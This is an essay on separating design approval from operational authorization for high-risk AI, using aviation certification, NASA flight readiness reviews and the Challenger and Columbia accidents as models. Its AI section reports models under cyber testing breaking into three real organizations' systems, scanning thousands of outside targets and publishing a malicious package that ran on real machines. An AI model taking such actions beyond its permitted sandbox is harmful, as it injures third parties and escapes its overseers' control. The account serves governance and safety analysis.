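# Separating design approval from operational authorization for high-risk AI systems

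## The two decisions and the ways to separate them

People make two decisions before they put a hazardous machine to use. Design approval is the decision that a system as designed meets its requirements and may operate within stated limits. Operational authorization is the decision that one particular system, in its present state, may do a particular job now. The approving body makes the first decision and the authorizing body makes the second, though a single office can be both. For example, under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), the agency certifies a crewed spacecraft for use "within its prescribed parameters" and then authorizes its flights one at a time.

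Whether different bodies should hold the two decisions is an open question for high-risk AI systems. That label covers frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, because the same model can help a hospital or an attacker and its makers cannot list its uses in advance. It also covers AI with a narrower job wherever an error can injure people or deny them rights: a driverless car, say, or software that screens claims for welfare payments. (The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" as a legal category with its own, narrower list.)

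### An airliner and a language model

US aviation rules distinguish design approval from airworthiness approval. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part of the online federal rules (eCFR), defines a design approval as a type certificate, which covers a whole model of aircraft, or some other approved design. An airworthiness approval, which can cover a single aircraft, is the Federal Aviation Administration's certification that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The handbook *Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate alone does not authorize anyone to operate an aircraft. The manufacturer normally seeks the type certificate, while the registered owner applies for the airworthiness certificate under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist.

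If a mechanic finds a cracked wing fitting on an airliner, that aircraft stays on the ground, even if its model has flown safely for years and nothing is wrong with the design. Conversely, a prototype can make test flights before its model has a type certificate, because the manufacturer needs those flights to earn one. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft and its condition, but the airline and the captain still decide whether to make a particular flight in that day's weather.

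In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched one underlying AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers as safeguards. These are separate AI systems that detect requests in areas such as cyberattacks and biology and pass them to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic had judged Fable's safeguards "robust enough for a general release", which amounts to a design approval. The US Commerce Department then used export controls to bar the company from distributing the models to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic shut off all access (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had not withdrawn its judgment of the design, and in its notice it apologized to customers and promised to restore access as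 soon as possible. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, about three weeks later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

AI models also run before anyone has approved them, because developers have to test them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models under test reached the open internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations. One of the models was a research prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release. It had no design approval for real-world use, but it scanned roughly 9,000 external targets before compromising a company's application.

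### What belongs to the design and what belongs to operation

An AI system's design includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It also includes the standing instructions that a developer or customer gives theRSystem, the safeguards that watch or block what it does, the tools it can call (such as a web browser or a way to run code), and its access rights to files, servers and accounts. The exact version of all these parts is the configuration. Changing any part creates a different configuration, and the approval of the old one may no longer hold.

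The parts of an AI system outside the weights can greatly affect what it does. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. Mythos 5 has the same weights, and the company describes its cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. Configurations used inside companies can differ even more. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a developer may let an internal system edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An authorizing body would learn little about these internal configurations from a safety test of the public chatbot.

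Tools and access rights involve both design and operation. Whether a model may have a browser is a design decision, but someone has to check during operation whether the browser on a particular machine can currently reach the open internet. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the machines had internet access despite a statement in the prompt that there was none. The guidance in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every cyber evaluation, which is a small-scale operational check.

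Design approval comes with operating limits, the conditions of use for which the design was tested and approved. An aircraft's flight manual must state these limits and, under the eCFR text, the highest air temperature at which the manufacturer demonstrated engine cooling. The engines may well run fine on a hotter day, but nobody has shown that they do. For an AI system, the limits might specify the permitted users, tasks and tools, and how long the system may work without a person checking.

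Safeguards always leave some known risk, called residual risk, which a named person must accept. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat all the safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that complete prevention was probably impossible, so launching the model meant accepting the residual risk.

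Operation starts well before a product launch. A test is still development while its environment stays sealed. Once the system has a live connection, its mistakes can reach people who never agreed to take part, and the test becomes a form of operation. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In one, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. These models were in operation even though nobody at Anthropic had decided to put them into operation.

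Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, also counts as operation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's law covers such use as an open question. This uncertainty matters when a company decides not to release a model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI made this decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Staff can still use an unreleased model, so whether to deploy it internally is a separate decision.

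Developers can release a model in steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access (where the developer keeps the model on its own servers) as strategies for different levels of risk. Mythos 5 was a limited release and Fable 5 a general one. Each time access widens, new users bring new purposes, so each expansion needs its own authorization.

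### Three splits that are easy to confuse

People who want the two decisions separated may mean quite different things. Separating design approval from operational authorization means deciding whether a system is sound within set limits separately from whether a particular copy of it may do a particular job today. This leaves open who makes each decision and what other responsibilities those people have.

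Separating technical judgment from responsibility for cost and schedule addresses pressure on the people making the judgment. In a 1993 review of the space shuttle's software, the National Academies warned that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when they should extend them. That pressure can affect a design approval as much as a launch.

Assessing a system's risk is also a separate role from deciding whether to accept that risk. US government computer security keeps the roles apart, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) has separate terms for the "control assessor" and the "authorizing official". Under the security requirements that the Aerospace Corporation publishes for space systems, the authorizing official must be a federal employee, who reviews the evidence, decides whether the system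 may operate and is accountable for accepting the risk.

An organization can have any of these splits without the others. A company that hires an outside auditor separates the assessor from the decider, but its chief executive may still both approve the design and authorize the release. A safety team with no sales targets can judge free of commercial pressure and still make both decisions. A company can also assign the two decisions to different vice-presidents but hold both responsible for meeting the launch date, which leaves both under commercial pressure.

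### Degrees of separation

Design approval and operational authorization can also be separated to different degrees, from a new set of checks to a body that the developer neither employs nor pays. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| Degree | What is new in the operational decision | What the two decisions still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Fresh checks of this copy and this use | The meeting and the people in it |
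| Separate meeting | Its own agenda and record, and a real chance to refuse | The official who decides |
| Separate official | A different person signs | Line managers and their goals |
| Separate organization | A unit with its own management | A parent body and its money |
| Separate employer and funding | A body outside the developer's payroll and budget | Often, the developer's information |

Engineering standards grade independence similarly. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a scale of independent person, independent department and independent organization (reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*). It requires more independence when a plant depends more on the safety system. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the idea for mining equipment and defines an independent person as someone separate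 from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase under review. However, these scales apply to assessors and don't specify how independent an authorizing body should be from an approving body.

An organization chart may not show whether a checker is independent. Omron explains in its guide to the standard that an in-house unit can qualify as an independent organization if its management and resources are separate from the main development's, while some companies have to go outside even to find an independent person. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which concerns independent checks of software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Managerial independence means that the checkers choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that their budget is held outside the development organization. NASA funds its checking program through a central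 directorate, but projects may also buy services directly, so a checker can still have a financial tie to a project.

Full separation of employer and funding is hard to achieve in AI because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. The paper's remedies for auditors include public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, and restrictions on other paid work. An outside authorizing body would need similar rules.

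### The case for separation and the case against

The argument for separating the two decisions is that it brings fresh judgment. People who have spent years on a design have defended its compromises many times, and refusing to let it operate can look like admitting they were wrong. A separate authorizing body can refuse without disowning its own work. Newcomers also look for problems in different places. NASA's software handbook reports that problems in the shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and it credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems. This account favors NASA's own checking program, and it concerns people who assess systems rather than those who authorize them. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the designers' confidence is enough.

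The first argument against separation is that it loses knowledge. Designers know which margins are thin and which test they nearly failed, and much of this is never written down. NASA has its staff follow its contractors' work closely so that both sides keep "a common basis of knowledge about the system", which takes time and people. An outside body reviewing a company's internal AI systems would start with less knowledge because, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators learn about those systems mostly when the company chooses to tell them. Separation can also leave a risk that nobody takes responsibility for. The open internet connection in the July incidents came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, and neither knew the connection was there. They had divided the work of a test, not approval from authorization, but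 the same kind of gap can occur whenever two organizations each assume that the other has checked. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

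## How NASA approves a spacecraft design and then a flight

NASA publishes its rules for certifying a crewed spacecraft's design and for certifying each flight, including the statements that officials sign, so an outsider can see who makes each decision and on what evidence.

The table combines rules from three documents. *NASA Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NASA, 2023) sets out the reviews that programs across the agency go through and is in effect until July 2028. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) covers lunar landers and other vehicles that carry crews beyond low Earth orbit. The commercial crew plan mentioned in the previous section covers the SpaceX and Boeing capsules that take astronauts to the International Space Station, and it is the source for the company's role in the table.

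| Step | Main input | Who judges and who decides | What they can decide | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | Draft requirements and an early safety analysis | A review board reports; a decision authority signs | Start the preliminary design | Agreed requirements |
| Preliminary design review | A first design and a plan for testing it | As above | Start the detailed design | An approved test plan |
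| Critical design review | The detailed design | As above | Start building | Building specifications and operating limits |
| Design certification review | Test and analysis results for one configuration | The Commercial Crew Program runs it | Certify the design for a test flight | A baseline for checking the real vehicle |
| Human-rating certification | Safety evidence from all the earlier reviews | Technical chiefs concur on waivers; NASA's Associate Administrator grants it | Allow crews to use the design for a class of missions | Certified limits |
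| Flight readiness review | Records of this vehicle, this crew and any changes | A program board, then an agency board | Certify the flight or withhold the certificate | A signed certificate and a list of open work |
| Launch readiness review | Proof that the open work is finished | The company leads; its managers and NASA's decide together | Go ahead with the launch or hold it | Control of the countdown |

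### Approving the design

The first three reviews follow the same procedure. The technical team, the project manager and the review board's chair agree beforehand on what counts as success. The board checks the evidence, and its chair reports to the management committee that oversees the program. A senior official, called the decision authority, then signs a memo stating that the project has completed the review. The board judges the work, but someone else lets the project continue. NASA explains that for a whole program, the early reviews and another by the governing management council lead up to a formal approval called a key decision point.

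A review isn't complete until the technical authority agrees on how the project will deal with each problem the board has raised. The technical authorities are engineers, safety officers and medical officers who judge technical risk and do not report to the program's managers.

At the requirements review, the team must propose a way to verify each requirement. A requirement that a capsule be "safe" would not pass, because no test could verify it. At the preliminary design review, the design must meet every technical requirement or have a waiver, which is written permission to operate without meeting a stated requirement. The team also lists potential single point failures, where one broken part could disable the system.

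By the critical design review, the team must define the operating limits and give a reason for accepting each single point failure on the list. The team sets these limits before the flight vehicle is built, and later tests may show that the limits need changing. If the review succeeds, the project can begin full-scale fabrication, assembly and testing.

Design certification comes after much of that testing. In the commercial crew program, the design certification review covers the exact configuration of a test flight and takes place two to five months before a company's first test flight. NASA must finish this review before it begins the readiness process for the flight. NASA later certifies the system for regular missions in an agency-level review. After that, each mission has a smaller certification review, at least four months before launch, for new requirements and mission-specific designs.

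### Certifying that a design can carry people

Human-rating certification is NASA's formal decision that a design is acceptably safe for a crew. Under the rules in Bayt, it covers a set of reference missions, each defining a class of flights by the performance and operations they need. To certify a design, NASA has to confirm that it chose the right requirements, verify that the system meets them, draw on experience from earlier spaceflight and accept the remaining technical risk to the crew. NASA therefore first accepts this risk well before anyone picks a launch date.

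The program supplies 23 kinds of evidence across five reviews. For example, it first provides its list of waivers at the requirements review and updates it at the other four. Some evidence can exist only at the end, such as the results of test flights and the plan for keeping the system in its "as-certified" condition.

The head of NASA's exploration directorate requests the certification, and the NASA Associate Administrator, a more senior official, grants it. NASA's chiefs of engineering, safety and health, and the director of Johnson Space Center, must agree to any waiver of the central requirements.

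The official definition calls this certification an "authorization" that allows the use of the system, which makes it sound like permission to fly. NASA evidently saw the problem, since the 2024 revision added a clarification that human rating is a design certification and that flight certification complements it. At every flight readiness review, the program manager must check that the mission stays within the certified limits. The manager must also look at design changes and at anomalies from the previous flight. (An anomaly is behavior outside what the approved design predicts, whether or not it does harm.)

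If the program manager, any technical authority or the director of Johnson Space Center finds that changes increase the risk to the crew, the program must ask the Associate Administrator to certify the system again. The new review covers only the affected parts.

The Orion capsule and the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries it, come under different rules, set out in NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017). That document has a printed expiry date of July 10, 2022, but NASA still appears to use it. Bayt (2024) treats it as the governing document, NASA includes it in a list of related human-rating documents, and GlobalSpec's standards catalogue marks it as active. In December 2023, NASA copied the 2017 document's technical requirements into a separate standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (2023), and left the certification process in the older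 document. The newer standard defines the certification as one granted by the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency.

### What the company and NASA each answer for

SpaceX and Boeing developed their own capsules, and NASA buys flights on them. The commercial crew plan calls this division of work "shared accountability". For each flight, the company certifies any changes to the approved system and asserts that the system meets the requirements. NASA is responsible for approving the evidence. Its Commercial Crew Program is responsible for most of the requirements, and the space station program for those that concern the capsule's connection with the station. NASA will not certify the flight if the system fails to meet the requirements. This arrangement later ran into serious difficulty with Boeing's Starliner.

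The contracts list in advance the documents that NASA must approve, including the company's management plans, test plan, hazard reports and proof that it has met each requirement. The plan calls this final approval "oversight". NASA also follows the company's daily work, and the plan calls this "insight". NASA looks more closely where a company has little experience, a design is new or margins are small. For the riskiest items, it runs its own models and simulations on the company's data.

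Every certification of flight readiness covers four elements:

- Programmatic: the company follows its approved management plans, someone has closed or accepted every known risk, and the station is ready to receive the capsule.
- Design: NASA has accepted the resolution of all changes and anomalies since the certified baseline.
- As-built: this particular capsule and rocket match the drawings and specifications.
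- Operations: the launch site, procedures, controllers, recovery teams and crew are ready.

Each element has endorsement statements, which are divided into sub-statements. One as-built sub-statement, for instance, covers whether the company's production workers have kept their certification in critical skills. The managers of the program's offices endorse the statements that apply to them. The systems engineering office gives the final signature for all the design statements, and the mission management office gives it for the as-built and operations statements. The two offices split the programmatic statements. So even within the program, one office is responsible for the design and another for the built vehicle and its operation.

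The program's manager signed this detailed version of the plan, Revision B, in March 2021. A minor edit a year later changed the name of the directorate in charge, and other office names may have changed since.

### One requirement, from test to signature

NASA assigns each requirement to an office and to a named person in that office, called the requirement owner. For example, if a requirement sets how long the crew has to get out of the capsule in an emergency, its owner might be an engineer in the Spacecraft Office. Other offices and the technical authorities name people to review the evidence as it comes in.

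The company proposes in its verification plan how it will prove that a requirement is met, and NASA approves the plan. For an escape requirement, the obvious method is to have people climb out of a mockup. According to the commercial crew plan, the mockup needs the same cabin layout, seats, restraints and hatch as the real capsule, but it doesn't need a working propulsion system. The responsible office also decides which tests NASA staff must follow so that NASA can sign off on the result later.

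If everyone gets out in time, the company submits a verification closure notice, which presents its proof for that requirement. The owner examines the notice, may draw on a separate NASA closure report, and takes a recommendation to a program board. The recommendation must include any residual risk. For example, the test subjects might have met the limit by only a few seconds, or nobody might have tried it with an injured crew member. Once the board agrees, the requirement is closed, and the proof becomes part of the case for certifying the design.

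A slow escape is also a hazard, so it would probably appear in a hazard report too. NASA approves these reports, which describe dangers and the controls against them. It then decides where government checks would be most useful and orders specific ones. An inspector may audit records, watch a manufacturing step or examine a finished part, such as the hatch on the capsule that will fly.

When a mission approaches months later, nobody repeats the escape test if nothing relevant has changed. NASA does not expect to reopen most of the requirements at this stage, and its evidence log for the flight focuses on differences from the certified system. If the company has moved a seat, for example, it needs a new or modified closure notice. Five program offices endorse the statement about hardware and software changes, and the systems engineering office signs it. A separate statement covers the human-error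 and usability analyses for the mission, and another confirms that the astronauts have trained on the system.

The company's manager then signs a statement that the system was designed, built and certified to NASA's requirements. The program manager signs a statement that NASA has approved all the closure notices and hazard reports. Neither could personally check every test, so they depend on the log, which links each task to its evidence and identifies the person accountable for it.

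### Exceptions and dissent

Some work is always unfinished when the boards meet. The plan distinguishes standard open work, which cannot be finished until a later planned event, from non-standard open work, which falls outside the normal process. Loading cargo that has to go aboard in the last 24 hours would be standard open work, while an unplanned repair to a leaking valve would be non-standard. An office can endorse its statements with standard open work outstanding, but non-standard work that will still be open at the agency's review requires a formal exception.

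The office that cannot endorse a statement files the exception, identifying the statement, describing the problem and the risk to the flight, and giving a date for finishing the work. Someone then has to carry out the necessary action and take the exception to the next review up. An exception normally applies to one mission only. It can end before the flight if the work gets done or the chair of the review board accepts the risk. An office does not need an exception if NASA has already approved a waiver for the unmet requirement. A requirement waived at the design stage therefore doesn't need a new exception at the flight review, although the boards still hear about accepted risks.

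Under NASA's policy, people who disagree with a decision can agree after all, disagree but fully support the decision, or file a formal dissent. Anyone at any level of the program can file a dissent, and members of the review board must make sure the board knows of it. The chair and a representative of the dissenter's organization together present the facts they agree on and their separate positions to higher management. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

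The chair can accept the risk and proceed with a launch despite a dissent, in which case NASA records the dissent alongside the endorsement it concerns. The dissenter gets a hearing before more senior people and a permanent record, which includes an audio recording of the meeting.

### The agency's approval and the last poll

NASA holds the flight readiness review twice. The manager of the Commercial Crew Program chairs the first review and prepares a recommendation. The head of NASA's space operations directorate chairs the second, agency-level review and makes the final decision. The board for the agency review includes the managers of the crew and station programs, the company's manager, NASA's chiefs of engineering, health and safety, and the directors of three NASA centers.

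At the end of each review, the chair polls the board. Members give a recommendation for their own area, but NASA expects them to speak up about problems outside it and to judge whether the discussion has explored the facts thoroughly. The chair must consider the answers but is not bound by them. However, the certificate is complete only when every board member has signed it, so a member who refused to sign would presumably force the dispute to a higher level of management.

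The technical chiefs sign statements that experts have properly described the residual risk and consider it reasonable, "in support of the Program's risk acceptance decision". They concur with the flight but leave it to the program to accept the risk. The head of space operations then signs a statement authorizing NASA's crew to fly on this mission, subject to satisfactory completion of standard open work.

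After the agency review, the company leads a launch readiness review, where company and program managers jointly decide whether to proceed. A mission management team then takes over. SpaceX chairs the team for its Dragon capsule, and Boeing chairs the team for Starliner. NASA has delegated real-time decisions to these teams, but it sits on both and keeps the authority to approve any risk above the level set for the flight. The day before launch, the team settles any remaining waivers and exceptions. During the countdown, it uses launch commit criteria, which are limits on critical measurements, paired with responses that managers have approved in advance. The team must approve any launch outside those limits.

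NASA authorizes the return to Earth separately from the launch, because a capsule that was fit to launch may develop a fault while docked. It holds another pair of readiness reviews before the capsule leaves the station, although it can combine them with the reviews for the next launch if one crew is directly replacing another. Managers consider what has happened to the capsule in orbit, the landing weather and any new risk, and the head of space operations must approve the return.

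### How far apart the two decisions are

NASA approves a spacecraft design and authorizes a flight in separate meetings, using different evidence. The NASA Associate Administrator gives the main design approval by certifying the crew transportation system, while the head of one directorate gives the main authorization for each flight. It makes sense for the more senior official to approve the design, because a mistake in the design can affect every mission that uses it.

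The participants in the two decisions overlap much more. The technical authorities and the company take part in both. The systems engineering office maintains the design certification and reports on it at the program's flight readiness review. Even the separation at the top is incomplete, because the head of space operations both approves changes to a capsule's human-rating package and authorizes the flight. Everyone involved works for NASA or for the company it pays, so NASA does not have two independent bodies making these decisions.

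Many people at the flight review also took part in approving the design, so they know its weak points without having to reconstruct them from documents, but they have also already accepted those weak points once. Because NASA does not reopen most closed requirements, its flight review is better suited to finding a vehicle that differs from the approved design than to finding a flaw in the design itself. Reviewers are likely to reconsider such a flaw only if a change affects it, an earlier flight produced an anomaly, or someone dissents.

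## Challenger and Columbia: design flaws that passed flight readiness reviews

NASA lost two space shuttles to design flaws that it had already seen in flight many times. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Seven astronauts died in each accident. Managers had certified each shuttle as ready at a flight readiness review before launch.

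Most of the evidence comes from two official investigations, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

### The booster joint, from certification to waiver

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments stacked end to end. Where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings had to seal the gap as the motor ignited, with the second ring as a backup. Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly at the joint and shielded its single ring, while Thiokol's rings had only a layer of putty to protect them.

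Thiokol expected ignition pressure to close the joint and squeeze the rings. In a 1977 test with pressurized water, the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. The company doubted that this would cause serious problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In two memos he drafted in 1978 and 1979, Ray warned of catastrophic hot gas leaks and reported that the second ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The commission found no reply from the chief engineer who received them.

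In 1980, a NASA committee studying the whole shuttle asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. The booster program answered that existing and scheduled tests were enough, and in September the committee accepted the certification. The commission later called that certification inadequate. Thiokol had fired its test motors horizontally, although the flight motors would stand upright for launch, and NASA had not required a test motor to match the flight configuration.

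NASA graded components by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980, it listed the booster joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that a complete failure could destroy the shuttle but the joint had a backup. NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second O-ring would seal once pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the second ring, and that December they changed the grade to Criticality 1, which meant the joint had no backup.

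The new grade meant the joint violated a program requirement that nearly every subsystem be able to survive one failure. NASA headquarters waived the requirement on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two shuttle managers told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, the official who signed it, denied any connection and said that people in the program had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

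Managers still talked as if the joint had a backup. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle program who was involved in the waiver, testified that he had expected two working seals except when small differences in the parts' dimensions added up badly. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical items contained that exception.

### How erosion became acceptable

The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever touching the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Damage was infrequent until the tenth flight, in February 1984, when gas eroded rings in two joints. Thiokol then calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Managers approved the next flight on the basis of that margin of about five percent. The calculation also assumed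 that the first ring would seal, which was the point in doubt.

Headquarters ordered a formal review of the joints but did not make it a condition of the next flight. The response was due at the end of May 1984 and arrived in August 1985.

A leak test was making the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, workers forced air between its two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that later channeled hot gas onto the ring. At test pressures of 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, only one of the first nine flights had a problem in a field joint, a joint between segments that workers assembled at the launch site. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of the missions had one. Engineers knew that higher pressure could damage the putty, but at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

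In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the first ring in several joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely. The company's tests that spring supported the idea. When engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

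In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the gas had then eroded the second ring.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint stood until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to believe it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy also had the authority to lift the constraint, and he lifted it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that each time he had to show the latest damage was within past experience. He did not put a constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too.

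### What the top-level review heard

Flight approval moved up through four levels. The contractor certified its hardware at Level IV, Marshall's project managers reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle program manager in Houston was responsible for Level II, and headquarters held the final review at Level I. The Rogers Commission went through the briefing papers to see how much information about the O-rings had reached Level I.

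| Level I review | What booster engineers or managers knew | What Level I heard about the rings |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Gas had eroded a ring on the second flight | Nothing |
| March 1983 | The joint no longer counted as having a backup | A change of grade was pending, but was not an open item |
| March 1984 | Two joints had eroded on one flight | Some erosion was possible, and a test showed enough margin |
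| February 1985 | Cold had probably made the leaks worse | The risk was acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy"; nothing about cold |
| July 1985 | A first ring had failed to seal | A higher leak-check pressure had resolved the problem; nothing about a launch constraint |
| January 15, 1986 (Challenger) | Erosion was recurring and the constraint was still in force | The previous flight had no anomalies, and there were no major problems |

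Information was lost as the February 1985 review moved up to Level I. Marshall's managers had seen an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature. Nine days later, Level I saw two charts, which justified the flight by citing a redundancy that NASA had officially ruled out two years earlier.

Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the erosion, and headquarters had received a detailed briefing in August 1985. The slides listed every known case and called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing contained enough information to require a fix before the next flight. However, the briefing took place outside the readiness reviews, and headquarters discussed the joint as a design problem without involving Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager responsible for preparing the flights.

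In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problems in Marshall's tracking system, although Thiokol was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request for Thiokol, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said it was why the problem wasn't raised at Challenger's readiness reviews, but the last of those reviews had taken place eight days earlier.

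### The night before Challenger's launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. The Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct the argument that followed.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management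 hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund later said they had ended up trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready.

The participants did not agree on the motor's operating limits. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified for 40 to 90°F and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. That much propellant cools very slowly, so a booster could meet this limit while its joints were at freezing temperatures. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if the launch rules had contained a 53-degree limit. Nobody had settled the question during certification, so managers had to settle it by telephone the night before the flight.

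They also misread the flight data. They compared temperatures only among flights with ring damage and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to take the matter to Level II. Late that night, he and Mulloy called Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the rings. Mulloy regarded the dispute as a Level III issue that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved without breaking any launch rule. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the director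 of the launch center and the Level I official in charge.

The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. The commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

### Columbia and the falling foam

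NASA redesigned the booster joint and resumed flights after 32 months. The flaw that destroyed Columbia, foam breaking off the external tank, had been there since the first shuttle flight in 1981. The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at hundreds of degrees below zero, and the foam insulated it to prevent ice that could fall onto the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark some of them, and the designers had assumed that only tiny particles would hit them. The design requirements therefore prohibited debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear due to heating.

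No shuttle mission met the debris requirements. After the first flight, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the orbiter to fly if they had known about the debris in advance. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam, shaped by hand, where the orbiter was attached to the external tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven flights, about one in ten of those with usable pictures.

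For years, when NASA noticed that foam had broken off the ramp, it recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. But managers closed the first of these anomalies, in 1983, after repairing the orbiter's tiles and without correcting the cause. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project said that foam loss was not a safety issue. These positions were incompatible, because accepting a risk means admitting that it exists. Managers increasingly called foam strikes "in-family", meaning similar to earlier ones, and treated them as damage to repair between flights.

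NASA had a clear warning in 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit the orbiter Atlantis and left more than 700 marks. The debris knocked off a tile, exposing the skin beneath to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate, and the commander later told the board that the heat might have burned through without it.

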